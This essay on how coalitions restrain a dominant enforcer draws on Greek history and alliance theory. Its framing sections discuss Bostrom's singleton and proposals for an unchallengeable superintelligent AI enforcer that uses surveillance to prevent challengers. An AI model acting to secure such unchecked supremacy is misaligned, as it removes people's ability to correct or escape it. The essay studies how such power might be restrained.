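# Balancing coalitions against an overbearing guarantor, and what could replace them under an unrivalled AI enforcer

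## What is a guarantor of order, and why fear one that has no rival?

A guarantor of order is a power that enforces a settlement, or a set of rules, among cities, kingdoms or modern states that otherwise govern themselves. It steps in when one of them attacks another or breaks the settlement in some other way, so it must be stronger than the offender and any allies the offender can find combined. The same strength lets the guarantor break the rules itself. It can interpret the settlement in its own favour, or install its friends as rulers of a city whose independence it swore to protect. Weakening the guarantor until it can't do these things is not much of a remedy, because it probably couldn't keep the peace either.

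In the past, when the subjects of an overbearing guarantor had a remedy, it was often to combine against the guarantor or go over to a rival power. A guarantor that expected them to do so had a reason to behave.

A guarantor has the job of upholding an order, while a hegemon is a state much stronger than any other in its system, whether or not it guarantees anything. Sparta became a guarantor in 386 BC, when the Greek cities swore to a common peace and Sparta undertook to enforce it. Rome was the hegemon of the western Mediterranean after it beat Carthage in 202 BC, but the peoples there had no common settlement for it to uphold. One state is often both, since enforcement takes strength, but a guarantor can also be weaker than its subjects put together, which gives them some hope of resisting it. Defense Priorities' *Grand Strategy* (2024), a primer from a Washington think tank that favours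 a smaller American military role abroad, defines hegemony more strictly, as dominance over all other states. By that measure, the Habsburgs, Bourbon and Napoleonic France, and Germany in both world wars all tried for hegemony in Europe and failed.

A government does far more than a guarantor. The French government, for example, taxes the people of Lyon, writes their laws and tries them in its courts. Immanuel Kant argued in *On Perpetual Peace* (1795) that every state has lawgivers above and a people below who obey, so many nations inside one state would amount to a single nation. He hoped instead for a league of states that would leave its members separate and only secure their freedom, with no power to coerce them. A guarantor falls between a state and such a league. It can coerce communities, but only to uphold the settlement, and it leaves them to run the rest of their own affairs. It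 can easily become a government if it keeps adding rules.

### What a weaker unit can do

Balancing means allying or arming against the strongest or most threatening power. Defense Priorities distinguishes internal balancing, in which a state turns its own wealth, technology and population into military force, from external balancing, in which it seeks allies and tries to keep its adversaries from finding any. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union relied mainly on internal balancing, because no third power was big enough to change the balance by joining one side. A counter-coalition is an alliance formed to resist or restrain the strongest power. Such alliances seldom last. *Grand strategy: Alliances* (McCallion, 2024) describes alliances in general as usually temporary and made against a particular common threat.

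The strongest state may not be the most threatening. In *Testing theories of alliance formation*, the political scientist Stephen Walt (1988) argued that scholars who looked only at the distribution of capabilities made faulty predictions about who would ally with whom. Walt instead measures threat by a state's total power, how near it is, how well it can attack, and how aggressive its intentions seem.

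Bandwagoning means siding with the threatening power, for safety or for gain. Earlier scholars mostly focused on safety and treated bandwagoning as giving in. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, objected that states more often join the winning side because they want something, and that they will do so even without a serious threat. David Hume's *Of the Balance of Power* (1752) gives an example. Philip V of Macedon stayed neutral in the war between Rome and Carthage until he saw the victories of the Carthaginian general Hannibal. He then allied with Carthage, agreeing to help it conquer Italy in return for troops to help him subdue the Greek cities afterwards.

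Buck-passing means leaving other states to resist an aggressor. Christensen and Snyder (1990) argue in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* that states do this to avoid the burden of resisting, or because they expect to gain while the others weaken one another. They take an example from the theorist Kenneth Waltz. When Hitler's army occupied the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's chance to take the lead in opposing Germany. As the German threat grew, some British and French leaders could hope that Germany and Russia would hold each other in check or fight to the finish. While states pass the buck, an aggressor can defeat its opponents one at a time.

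A unit under a guarantor can also switch to a rival guarantor, or threaten to switch in order to get better treatment. In the 1970s Egypt moved from the Soviet side to the American, and Ethiopia moved the other way.

The last option is submission, in which the weaker party stops resisting. Unlike a bandwagoner, it doesn't join the strong side's fight. Schweller quotes Waltz's explanation that the weak often drop their claims because "it is not sensible to tangle with" the strong. According to Hume, the Athenians ended up submitting. They had once been the busiest meddlers in Greece, but they gave up foreign affairs altogether and took no part in any contest except to flatter whoever won.

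Most of these choices depend on somebody else. Switching protectors needs a second protector, a counter-coalition needs partners, and buck-passing needs another state willing to fight. Even bandwagoning for profit needs a victim who still has property to divide. A unit can always submit, and it can arm alone if it has the means and the strong power does not stop it.

### Hume, Gibbon and Kant on universal empire

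Hume's essay argues that the ancients understood balancing, whether or not they had a phrase for it. His best evidence comes from Greece, where Athens backed Thebes against Sparta until the Thebans won at Leuctra, and then immediately sided with Sparta. The Athenians said they acted out of generosity, but Hume attributes the switch to jealousy of Thebes. He thinks the Greek cities turned on a leading state, "however moderate in the exercise of its authority," much as Athens used ostracism, a vote to banish a citizen who had become too powerful.

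That phrase is a problem for anyone who hopes that balancing will discipline a guarantor. If other states will balance against a leading state even when it is moderate, it has less reason to be moderate. In Walt's account, good conduct helps more, because a strong state that seems to mean no harm counts as less of a threat. If Walt is nearer the truth, the prospect of a coalition is much more likely to improve a guarantor's behaviour rather than just end its dominance sooner.

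Hume admits that Rome is the great exception in his essay, since no general confederacy ever formed against the Romans as they subdued their neighbours one after another. Rhodes and the Achaean League, both famous for prudence, helped Rome against the kings who might have checked it. Kings such as Massinissa of Numidia also advanced Rome's conquests, without suspecting that they were bringing about their own subjection. The only ruler Hume finds in Roman history who saw the danger is Hiero of Syracuse, an ally of Rome who sent help to Carthage when its mercenaries rebelled. The Greek historian Polybius, whom Hume quotes, explains that Hiero needed Carthage to survive both to keep his lands in Sicily and to keep Rome's friendship. If Carthage fell, the remaining power could do whatever it chose without opposition. Polybius draws the general rule: "nor ought such a force ever to be thrown into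 one hand." Hiero had no quarrel with Rome at the time, but he helped its rival survive so that Rome would still need to treat him well.

Hume approved of Britain's wars to balance French power, but he blamed more than half of them, and all of the country's public debts, on British vehemence. The peace that Britain signed in 1697 had been on offer in 1692, and the terms it accepted in 1748 had been available in 1743. Britain's allies, sure of British help, came to count its forces as their own and refused reasonable settlements.

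Edward Gibbon's *Of the Constitution of the Roman Empire in the Age of the Antonines* (1776), the third chapter of his *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*, describes Rome when nobody could resist it any longer. Gibbon judged the years from the death of Domitian in AD 96 to the accession of Commodus in 180 the happiest that the human race had known. But that happiness depended on the character of one man. A vicious heir would inherit the same absolute power, and the senate and the law could make a good emperor look better but could not correct a bad one. Rome had already lived through some eighty years of tyranny, with one short respite, under Tiberius, Nero and others like them. The same unrivalled office had produced both the best government and some of the worst, and no outside power had any say in which it would be.

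Gibbon argued that a bad Roman emperor's victims were worse off than those of other tyrants, partly because they had nowhere to go. In the divided Europe of Gibbon's own day, a ruler unchecked by his conscience or his people would still feel "a gentle restraint" from the example of his equals, the fear of censure, the advice of his allies and the dread of his enemies. Anyone he persecuted could cross a nearby border and find safety, a living, the freedom to complain and perhaps the means of revenge. Under Rome, the world became "a safe and dreary prison" for the emperor's enemies. Beyond the frontiers were ocean, desert, hostile tribes and client kings who would gladly hand back a fugitive to please the emperor.

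Gibbon names no European tyrant who drew back for any of these reasons, and he calls the restraint gentle, so we have only his word for half of the contrast. His argument about escape is stronger. *Edward Gibbon on the Snowden Affair*, a 2013 blog post, applied it to Edward Snowden, the American contractor who revealed his government's mass surveillance and found refuge in Russia. The post concedes that Russia was hardly known for respecting human rights, but Russia protected Snowden because it was independent of the government pursuing him. Gibbon was writing about individuals, who can flee across a border. The closest a city can come to that is to transfer its allegiance to another protector.

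Kant objected to a single world ruler in *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, a supplement to his 1795 essay. He granted that independent neighbours with no federation to restrain them are in a state of war, even without open fighting, but he preferred this to a merger of all states under one superior power. He thought laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy becomes a "soulless despotism" that stifles its subjects' potential for good and then falls into anarchy. It would bring a kind of peace by weakening every other power, which Kant called the burial ground of freedom. He wanted peace to rest on an equilibrium among powers that still compete vigorously.

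Kant accepted common laws for states in principle, writing in the main essay that reason would have them give up their lawless freedom, as individuals have done, and accept public laws backed by force. States refuse to do this in practice, so he settled for an expanding alliance against war that cannot compel its members, and he admitted that war might still break out at any time. The opening dilemma applies to this alliance too, because its inability to coerce its members makes it little danger to their freedom but also unreliable at keeping the peace.

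### Bostrom's singleton

Hume and Kant both took comfort in the belief that universal empires do not last. Kant expected the law to weaken with distance. Hume expected the army to decay because noblemen would stay at court rather than serve on a remote frontier, so the ruler would arm mercenaries, who would then turn on him. Both predictions are about human officials and soldiers.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It also has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. Bostrom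 argues that a good singleton could end arms races and solve other problems that independent states fail to solve. He also recognises that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it, and no other state is left to invade, take in emigrants or set a better example.

Hume's consolation may not apply to a singleton. Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would be as rigid and inefficient as large human bureaucracies, and he thinks one could be perpetually stable if surveillance and other security technologies kept challengers from emerging. It need not look like an empire, since a superintelligent machine might enforce only certain background conditions, such as security, and be almost undetectable in daily life. It would then be a guarantor in the ordinary sense, with few duties, but it would still have a singleton's powers in reserve.

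People have begun to seriously propose such an AI enforcer. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (Eric Neyman, 2025) proposes that the leading powers build a superintelligent AI to keep the peace between countries and stop anyone from creating an equally powerful AI that might oppose it. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) extends the idea to other stars, with an "unchallengeable" enforcer aboard every craft that leaves the solar system, so that distance would not weaken the law or offer a refuge from it. Hiero could send help to Carthage and Snowden could fly to Moscow because another power existed. What would restrain an enforcer if no one could combine against it or flee to a rival?

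## How does the prospect of a coalition restrain a stronger power?

A coalition can restrain a guarantor without forming, as long as the guarantor expects its subjects to unite against an abuse and win. In 1942, the political scientist Quincy Wright described the balance of power as a system that keeps every state convinced that, if it attacked, "it would encounter an invincible combination of the others." Niou, Ordeshook and Rose quote this definition in *System stability and the balance of power* (1989) before asking when such a system would work.

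Suppose a guarantor protects six cities and wants to put a garrison in one of them, which the settlement forbids. The prospect of a coalition will stop it only if all of these hold:

1. The other cities would find out about the garrison.
2. Enough of them would see it as a threat to themselves, and not just as one city's bad luck.
3. They could communicate and agree on a response before the guarantor stopped them.
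4. Their joint strength would be enough to beat the guarantor, or at least to make the garrison cost more than it was worth.
5. Each city would trust the others to stay in the fight.
6. The guarantor would foresee all this, and would expect the cities to leave it alone if it behaved.

The guarantor can undermine whichever of these conditions is weakest. It might describe the garrison as a favour to the city, or forbid the cities to exchange envoys. It might also misjudge them. If it doesn't expect a coalition, the prospect of one doesn't restrain it, even if a coalition later forms and defeats it. Restraint is also hard to observe, because when the prospect of a coalition deters an abuse, there is no war and often no record that anyone considered the abuse.

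### How much strength is enough?

Suppose the guarantor has a strength of 40 and each of the six cities has 10. The cities' strengths add up to 60, but allies argue about command and arrive late, so assume poor coordination cuts their joint strength by a fifth. All six together then have 48 and prevail. If the guarantor bribes or frightens one city into staying at home, the other five have only 40, which equals the guarantor's strength, so they no longer prevail.

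| Guarantor's strength | Cities needed to beat it | Cities it must detach to be safe |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4 | 3 |
| 35 | 5 | 2 |
| 40 | 6 | 1 |
| 50 | no coalition is enough | 0 |

At 50, the cities can win only if they coordinate better, keeping more than five-sixths of their paper strength.

The guarantor gains most from "divide and rule" in the middle of this range. At 40, it has to win over only one of the six cities, and any one will do, so they may underbid one another for the bribe. The guarantor could take 2 from each of five cities, pay 3 to the sixth and keep 7. Louis XIV of France did something similar before he attacked the Dutch in 1672. Schweller recounts that Louis offered rewards to nearly all the powers that had previously opposed him, including £225,000 a year and land around the Scheldt estuary for Charles II of England.

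Above 48, the guarantor doesn't need to divide the cities. It can take from all six, including the one it used to pay, because paying that city was worthwhile only while a coalition could still win. A far-sighted city would therefore ask for its money in advance, because nothing obliges the guarantor to keep paying once the coalition has collapsed.

A city that joins the guarantor weakens the coalition more than one that stays neutral. At a strength of 30, the guarantor must persuade three cities to stay neutral, but if a single city joins it and adds its full 10, the guarantor has 40 against the remaining five cities' combined 40.

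### The resistance threshold

The numbers so far make the outcome of a war certain, which it never is. Suppose instead that resisting costs a city *c*, succeeds with probability *p*, and if successful ends an abuse worth *d* to that city. The expected gain from resisting is *p* times *d*, so the city resists when

*p* × *d* > *c*, or equivalently *d* > *c*/*p*.

A subject will put up with any abuse up to its resistance threshold, *c*/*p*, where *c* is the cost of resisting and *p* is the chance of success. With a cost of 3, the threshold is 4 when the chance is 0.75, 10 when it is 0.3, and 100 when it is 0.03. The guarantor can therefore abuse its subjects severely without being invincible. Each time it cuts their chance of success by a factor of ten, it can treat them ten times worse before they find it worth fighting.

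A guarantor that knows the threshold is 10 also has a reason to keep each abuse at 9. If a city judges each abuse separately, it could put up with ten of them, 90 in total, without resisting. A city that adds them up, or treats the first as a precedent, will fight sooner.

The formula also leaves out punishment after defeat. If losing brings a penalty *k*, the threshold rises to (*c* + (1 − *p*)*k*)/*p*. With a cost of 3, a 0.3 chance of success and a penalty of 10, the threshold rises from 10 to about 33. Honour and fear don't fit the formula well either. People sometimes fight for honour when they are almost sure to lose, and fear can keep them quiet when the odds are decent.

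A bigger difficulty is that the chance of success depends on what everybody else does. Say it is 0.75 if all six cities resist and 0.03 if one resists alone. If stopping an abuse is worth 20 to a city and resisting means a loss of 3, the city should resist with the others (0.75 × 20 = 15) but not alone (0.03 × 20 = 0.6). Its decision therefore depends on what it expects the others to do. Gitmez, Robinson and Shadmehr (2024), in *Missing Discussions*, a paper on limits to rulers' power in Islamic political thought, model a revolt in which each citizen joins only if the personal loss from doing so is below a threshold. In the limiting case of their model, almost the whole majority revolts when these losses are generally below a tipping point, and almost nobody does when they are above it. A modest increase in repression could therefore end almost all resistance if losses were already close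 to that point.

### Why would a city pay for a coalition that others will fight for?

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) treated defence as a public good. Once an alliance deters a common enemy, every member is safer whether or not it paid, and protecting one more member usually costs little. They imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which pay the same price for defence, though Big Atlantis values it more. Suppose that on their own Big Atlantis would buy 10 units and Little Atlantis 4. Once they are allies, Little Atlantis already has more defence than it would have bought, so it buys none, and Big Atlantis pays for all 10. In a more realistic version, where spending on defence leaves a country less for everything else, Little Atlantis pays something, but less than its share.

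The alliance also buys too little defence, because each member stops spending when another unit is worth less to it than the price, even though the others would benefit too. If a warship costs 10 and is worth 2 to each of six cities, it is worth 12 to them together, but no single city will build it.

Olson and Zeckhauser tested their model on 1964 figures for NATO. The United States spent 9.0% of its gross national product on defence and Luxembourg 1.7%. Across the fourteen members with figures, the rank correlation between the size of an economy and the share spent on defence was 0.49. Portugal fitted worst. It had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7%, more than any member except the United States. Much of its army served a purpose that no ally would pay for, because Portugal was fighting an independence movement in Angola. Without Portugal, the correlation rises to about 0.73.

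According to the Cato Institute (2023), the United States has accounted for about 36% of the allies' combined GDP but over 61% of their defence spending since about 1960. Free-riding may not be the only cause of this imbalance. Cato also argues that American leaders cared more about controlling their allies than about sharing costs fairly. Lanoszka, in *Do Allies Really Free Ride*, objects that Cold War allies didn't free-ride as a first resort, and that if Europeans seem to do so now, it is because they agreed with Washington not to acquire nuclear weapons, which would explain part of the gap.

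A coalition against the strongest power may lack what NATO had, a member with enough at stake to pay for the common defence alone. *Burden Sharing in Alliances*, a set of University of Warwick lecture notes, describes the choice as a game between two countries, each of which can defend the whole region or only itself. Suppose defending the region is worth 4 to each country and costs 6, which they split if both take part. Each gains 1 if both defend it, but a country that defends it alone loses 2 while the other gains 4. Each does better by defending only itself, whatever the other does, so neither defends the region and both gain nothing. If the region's defence were worth 8 to one of them, that country would pay the whole 6 itself. A large victim can therefore pay for a coalition's defence alone, but six cities of equal size may each wait for another to start.

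Free-riding should be less tempting when the guarantor is only just beatable. If the guarantor's strength is 40, the coalition needs every city, so a city that stays at home defeats the coalition it hoped would protect it. If the strength is 30, four of the six cities are enough, so two can expect to benefit without fighting, but the coalition loses if three try this. Olson and Zeckhauser also make an exception for all-out war, when a country may want all the defence it can get. Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as the United States mobilised beside it. Few abuses by a guarantor would frighten its subjects as much as a war like that.

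They add that allies who distrust one another may keep larger armies, since each army is also useful against the other allies. This would help a coalition reach the strength it needs, but it would also make its members less sure that the others will stay.

### What counts as an abuse?

Subjects who are willing to bear the harms of resistance must still agree on when to resist. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, models this as a coordination problem among citizens who want to keep a sovereign within limits. Weingast argues that differences in the citizens' positions make this problem hard to solve without some central direction.

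Suppose a sovereign rules two groups, neither of which can stop it alone, and takes 3 units from the first. If both groups resist, the sovereign has to return the 3 units, but each group loses 1 unit by resisting. The first group would still come out ahead, while the second would lose 1 unit and gain nothing. If the sovereign then gives the second group 1 of the 3 units, that group does better by not resisting. It has a reason to help only if it expects to be the victim another time and thinks the first group will help it in turn. When both groups expect this, the sovereign keeps to the limits on its power out of self-interest. Weingast calls such limits self-enforcing and argues that a stable democracy depends on them.

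The two groups also need the same idea of where the limits are. If one group would fight only over taxes and the other only over religion, the sovereign can tax the second and persecute the first. A written settlement can help even without a court to enforce it, because it shows everyone which acts the others will probably resist. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast find that law must have certain qualities, including clarity, stability and openness, to coordinate penalties that ordinary people impose themselves, such as refusing to deal with an offender. A ban on foreign garrisons should therefore protect cities better than a promise to respect their autonomy, since the cities could argue for years about whether the guarantor had broken the promise.

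Common knowledge of the rules can also create resistance inside the stronger power. Dragu and Polborn (2021) consider a government that asks its officials to carry out policies that violate human rights. If the officials all know roughly what the law forbids, and know that their colleagues know it too, each can better predict whether the others will do as asked. On this account, publicising human rights laws can make a government more likely to obey them.

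### Can a coalition hold together without anyone to enforce it?

The six cities could sign a treaty against their guarantor, but they would normally rely on the guarantor to enforce treaties. Ertürk (2019), in *Elite Collective Agency and the State*, finds that elites inside a country face a similar problem. They have to deter the state from abusing its power while relying on it to discipline defectors in their own ranks.

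Game theorists have found that states can sometimes protect one another without enforceable promises. Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, modelled states that compete for resources and make no binding agreements. When total resources were fixed, systems of two to five states could be stable, and in one well-defined sense three was the most stable number. Conflict of interest made these systems more stable, and a greater ability to make binding agreements could make them less stable.

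Suppose three states have 40, 35 and 25 units of resources, and the two larger ones attack the smallest. If the state with 40 takes more than 10 units, it will hold over half of the total and can conquer its partner next. The partner therefore has a strong reason to change sides before that happens and rescue the victim. It would lose that reason if the attackers could bind themselves to divide the victim safely. Wagner concludes that states' inability to stop their allies from exploiting the division of a victim helps to keep victims independent, and suggests the American and Soviet quarrel over dividing Germany as a possible example.

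Robert Powell and Emerson Niou separately pointed out to Wagner that the victim might do even better by giving one attacker just enough to reach half of all resources. In the example, the smallest state gives 10 to the largest, leaving the three with 50, 35 and 15. The other two together now only match the largest, so they can no longer be sure of beating it, but the smallest loses less than it would in a war. Wagner replied that this works only if the other attacker cannot make a counter-offer.

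Niou and colleagues call a system stable when no state risks losing its sovereignty. It has resource stability when the distribution of wealth and power changes only because some economies do better than others. They find that both kinds of stability are possible with any number of countries.

These results are weaker than a guarantor's subjects would want. The state that went from 25 units to 15 counts as a success for system stability because it still exists. Similarly, a guarantor can take tribute from a city for centuries without abolishing it. Resource stability would rule out the tribute, but the guarantor could still dictate the city's religion. The rescue in Wagner's model also depends on no state having more than half of all resources. A state with that much can beat the rest combined, so the victim's neighbours have little reason to risk a war for it.

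### Do states in fact join against the strong?

The great coalitions of the twentieth century had more resources than their opponents, which would be hard to explain if states simply joined against the strongest side. In *Testing theories of alliance formation*, Walt notes that Britain, France and Russia had 27.9% of the world's industrial production in the First World War, against 19.2% for Germany and Austria. After Russia left and the United States joined, Germany's opponents had 51.7%. In the Second World War the United States, Britain and Russia together outspent Germany on defence by about 4.5 to 1. In 1950 the United States produced about 40% of the world's output and the Soviet Union 13.5%, yet the American alliance remained much richer than the Soviet one.

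Walt argues in *The origins of alliances* that states balance against threats, so a weaker but more aggressive power can face a larger coalition than a stronger, less aggressive one. He supports this with a study of Middle Eastern alliances between 1955 and 1979, in which states were more likely to ally against a threatening power than with it.

Schweller replies that Walt's choice of cases favours this result. Every state in Walt's sample faced a significant outside threat, so the sample could not show what greedy states do when they feel safe. In 1508 France, Spain and Austria joined forces to carve up Venice's territory. Italy declared war on France in 1940 mainly for gain, not for protection from Germany. Schweller calls such states jackals, since they follow a lion to eat what it leaves. Hitler let Italy, the Soviet Union, Hungary and others share in his conquests to keep them out of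 a rival coalition. Schweller thinks bandwagoning is much more common than Walt allows, because balancing requires heavy sacrifices, while joining the winner usually requires few and promises a reward.

The two disagree less than this suggests. Schweller accepts that a seriously threatened state will probably balance if it is strong, has credible allies available and does not think the war already lost. Recent evidence also suggests that having an alternative matters. According to its publisher, Vernon Press, Dylan Motin's book on the neighbours of China and Russia finds that few have sided with either power, and that those that did had a conflict with a third country and got little help from the United States. They include Armenia, Belarus and Pakistan, according to a review of the book in E-International Relations, *Bandwagoning in International Relations*. Most of the others could still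 hope for American support, whereas the subjects of an unrivalled guarantor would have no outside power to turn to.

The states Schweller calls jackals, which side with a stronger power for a share of the gains, are a serious problem for anyone who relies on coalitions to restrain a guarantor. A guarantor may keep its subjects from uniting against it by behaving well, but it may also do so by behaving badly and sharing the proceeds with enough of them. Schweller adds that rewards work better than force, because a state that joins under duress tends to desert at the first chance.

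## What did Greek cities do when the enforcer of their common peace abused it?

Early in 377 BC the Athenians invited other cities to join a league against Sparta, which for nine years had enforced a common peace among the Greeks and had broken it when that suited its interests. They carved the terms on a stone slab, much of which survives, and listed what they would not do to their allies. They had to be explicit because a century earlier they had led a similar league and turned it into an empire.

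### How Athens won and abused its first league

In 478 BC the Greeks were still fighting Persia, under the Spartan general Pausanias. The Athenian historian Thucydides reports that Pausanias became so overbearing that the allies asked Athens to lead them instead, and to resist Pausanias if he used force. Sparta recalled him and sent a replacement, whom the allies also refused to accept. The Spartans then gave up the command because they feared it would corrupt anyone they sent, wanted to be rid of the war, and thought Athens competent and friendly.

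Switching protectors is seldom as easy as it was here, where Athens already had a fleet in place and Sparta hardly minded giving up the leadership. But Pausanias apparently didn't expect the allies to leave, so their power to do so didn't prevent his abuses, though using it ended them.

Athens's new allies began as autonomous cities that met in common assemblies on the island of Delos. Some contributed ships and others money, and the first assessment came to 460 talents. Thucydides blames the allies for their loss of independence. Most of them disliked military service and chose to pay instead, so their money built up the Athenian fleet, and when they revolted they had neither ships nor experience. Naxos was the first to lose its freedom. Thasos revolted in 465 BC, and Sparta secretly promised to invade Athenian territory, but an earthquake and a serf revolt kept the Spartans at home. In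 the third year of the Athenian siege, the Thasians pulled down their walls, surrendered their ships and agreed to pay tribute.

Mytilene, on the island of Lesbos, kept its own navy and its independence until it revolted against Athens in 428 BC. In *The Peloponnesian War*, Thucydides gives its envoys a speech asking Sparta for help. They argue that an alliance is safe only while its members fear one another equally, because a member tempted to encroach on another then knows its odds are no better than even. They say Athens had spared Mytilene partly because it feared that Mytilene's navy might join Sparta's. Independent allies were also useful to Athens, since their presence on a campaign suggested that its cause was just. Athens could also lead the strong cities against the weak ones first, so that the strong would have nobody left to help them.

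Mytilene's envoys wanted a Spartan army, so they had a reason to make Athens sound dangerous. The Athenian politician Cleon called the revolt wanton aggression by a city that Athens had held in the highest honour. But even on the envoys' account, mutual fear was a poor safeguard. It weakened as Athens subdued the other allies, and it gave each side a reason to strike first, as Mytilene did when it revolted because it expected Athens to move against it.

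Sparta had refused to accept the Mytileneans as allies while it was at peace with Athens. Now it accepted them, but its other allies were busy with the harvest and mustered slowly. Its fleet arrived after Mytilene had surrendered. The Athenians voted to kill every man in the city, then changed their minds the next day.

### The King's Peace

Sparta defeated Athens in 404 BC but was soon at war with Athens again, along with several of Sparta's own former allies. Xenophon, an Athenian exile who admired Sparta, describes in his *Hellenica* the terms on which Persia ended that war in 387/6 BC. King Artaxerxes would keep the Greek cities of Asia, along with Clazomenae and Cyprus, and Athens would keep three islands. All other Greek cities, "both small and great," were to be independent, and Artaxerxes would make war by land and sea on anyone who refused the peace.

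Xenophon says that the Spartans became champions of the treaty and gained far more from it than they had from the fighting. When the Thebans wanted to swear to the treaty on behalf of all the cities of Boeotia, the region around Thebes, the Spartan king Agesilaus called up an army, and the Thebans gave way. He then threatened war until Argos withdrew its garrison from Corinth. The peace required both concessions, but they also weakened two of Sparta's enemies.

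Persia's threat was aimed at cities that rejected the peace, and it did little to restrain the state that enforced it. The historian Rung argues that Artaxerxes regulated Greek affairs only formally, while the Spartans, Athenians and Thebans used him for their own ends. The terms also did not define what independence ruled out. Lendon (1994) explains in *Thucydides and the 'Constitution' of the Peloponnesian League* that Sparta's treaties obliged its allies to follow it to war. Many historians think a majority of the allies had to approve first, though Lendon calls this constitution "alleged." In 371 BC an Athenian envoy, Autocles, told the Spartans that they were the greatest obstacle to the independence they were always demanding for others.

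### Mantinea, Olynthus and Thebes

Sparta's first victims were allies that had been disloyal in the war. In 385 BC Sparta ordered Mantinea to demolish its wall, complaining that the city had sent grain to Argos and served badly in Spartan campaigns. When the Mantineans refused, a Spartan army dammed the river flowing through the city until the water softened the brickwork and the wall began to crack. Sparta then made the people live in four separate villages. Xenophon admits that they disliked this at first, but says that the landowners were pleased because they now lived nearer their estates and under an aristocratic government. Diodorus, writing three centuries later in *The Historical Library of Diodorus the Sicilian*, adds that Mantinea asked Athens for help, but the Athenians declined because they didn't want to break the common peace, which should have protected Mantinea.

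Sparta had a better case against Olynthus, in the north. Envoys from two smaller cities complained that Olynthus was absorbing its neighbours and had threatened to attack the envoys' own cities if they didn't join its campaigns. One envoy, Cleigenes, urged Sparta to act before the absorbed cities found conquest profitable. He compared them to the Arcadians, who marched with Sparta to keep their own property safe and plunder other people's. These Arcadians would have fitted Schweller's description of jackals. Sparta's allies voted for an army of 10,000, and Xenophon notes that many of the speakers wanted to please Sparta. Any state could send money instead of men, a choice that had weakened Athens's allies a century before. Olynthus, starving, surrendered in 379 BC. It had to adopt Sparta's friends and enemies as its own, and Xenophon records that it also swore to follow wherever Sparta led.

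In 382 BC, while Sparta was sending troops north to Olynthus, the Spartan officer Phoebidas seized the Cadmea, the citadel of Thebes. He had camped outside the city, and Leontiades, one of its chief officials, offered to let him in. According to Xenophon, most Spartans were angry that Phoebidas had acted without orders, but Agesilaus argued that what mattered was whether the seizure was good for Sparta. The Spartans kept the citadel. They then tried Leontiades's rival Ismenias before three Spartan judges and one from each allied state, and the court had him executed, so the allies shared the blame.

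Diodorus alleges that Spartan commanders had secret orders to take the Cadmea if they got the chance, and that Sparta fined Phoebidas only for show. Xenophon mentions no such orders, but he reports that Phoebidas was serving as a Spartan governor four years later, which makes the punishment look hollow.

### The raid that brought Athens in

In 379 BC seven Theban exiles slipped into the city with daggers and killed its pro-Spartan rulers. Athenian troops crossed the border to help the citizens besiege the Cadmea, the city's citadel, and the Spartan garrison left under a truce. But when a Spartan army marched past Attica, Athens's home territory, the Athenians grew afraid. They tried two of their generals for having known of the plot, executed one and exiled the other.

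The Thebans now feared they would have to fight alone. Xenophon reports that they persuaded Sphodrias, the Spartan governor at nearby Thespiae, to invade Attica, and that people suspected a bribe. If he is right, the Thebans, who had suffered one Spartan abuse, arranged another to gain an ally. Sphodrias meant to seize Athens's port, Piraeus, before dawn, but he was still well short of it at daybreak, so he plundered some houses and turned back. Spartan ambassadors who happened to be in Athens said their government had known nothing and would put Sphodrias to death, and the Athenians believed them.

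A Spartan court then acquitted Sphodrias, although he had been too afraid to attend his trial. His son was close to the son of Agesilaus, and Agesilaus had decided that Sparta needed soldiers like Sphodrias. Many people thought the acquittal was the most unjust verdict ever given in Sparta. After this, Xenophon says, the Athenians put gates on Piraeus, began building ships and helped the Boeotians "with all zeal."

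The raid had cost Athens only some cattle and household goods. The acquittal was much more alarming, because it showed that Sparta would not punish its officers even for attacking a city it was at peace with. Pechatnova (2020) concludes that Agesilaus's defence of Phoebidas and Sphodrias was disastrous for Sparta, and partly blames him for its break with its allies and later defeat. But the verdict may only have hastened the league's formation. *Isocrates, IG ii2 43, Greek Propaganda and Imperialism* (1980) describes the league's charter as formalising the results of much earlier diplomacy.

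### What Athens promised

Attic Inscriptions Online's *Decree inviting states to join the Second Athenian League, 378/7 BC* gives an English translation of the league's charter, which a citizen named Aristoteles proposed. The charter's stated aim was to make the Spartans leave the Greeks free, autonomous, at peace and secure in their own territory. The next clause, later erased, was about keeping the King's Peace in force. Athens was therefore claiming to defend the peace against Sparta, its enforcer. The league was open to Greeks and non-Greeks in Europe and the islands but excluded the Persian king's subjects, so he had little reason to object.

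Each member would keep whatever constitution it liked, receive no garrison or governor, and pay no tribute. These bans were as clear as Hadfield and Weingast want laws to be, whereas the King's Peace had promised only independence.

The Athenians also gave up all their property, public and private, in the territory of cities that joined. From that year no Athenian could acquire a house or land there by purchase, as security for a loan or in any other way. Anyone from an allied city could report a breach to the allies' representatives, who would sell the property and split the proceeds equally between the informer and the allies. This was the best-designed clause in the charter, because it paid people to watch the Athenians and let the allies impose the penalty. The bans on garrisons, governors and tribute had no comparable procedure. The same gap would matter just as much in a charter for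 an AI enforcer.

The allies' representatives formed a council separate from the Athenian assembly. Diodorus says that it met in Athens and that every city had one vote. The Mytileneans had complained that in the first league so many cities had votes that they could not unite to defend themselves. The separate council at least gave the allies a regular place to compare grievances, though it was in the leader's city.

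If anyone attacked a member, Athens and the other allies had to help it by land and sea as fully as they could. Anyone who proposed annulling any part of the charter would lose his civic rights and property, and the Athenians and the allies would try him together. They could exile him or execute him and forbid his burial in Attica or on allied land. These penalties strongly discouraged hostile motions in the Athenian assembly, but a general could put troops into a city without proposing anything. The surviving text has rules for joining the league but none for leaving it.

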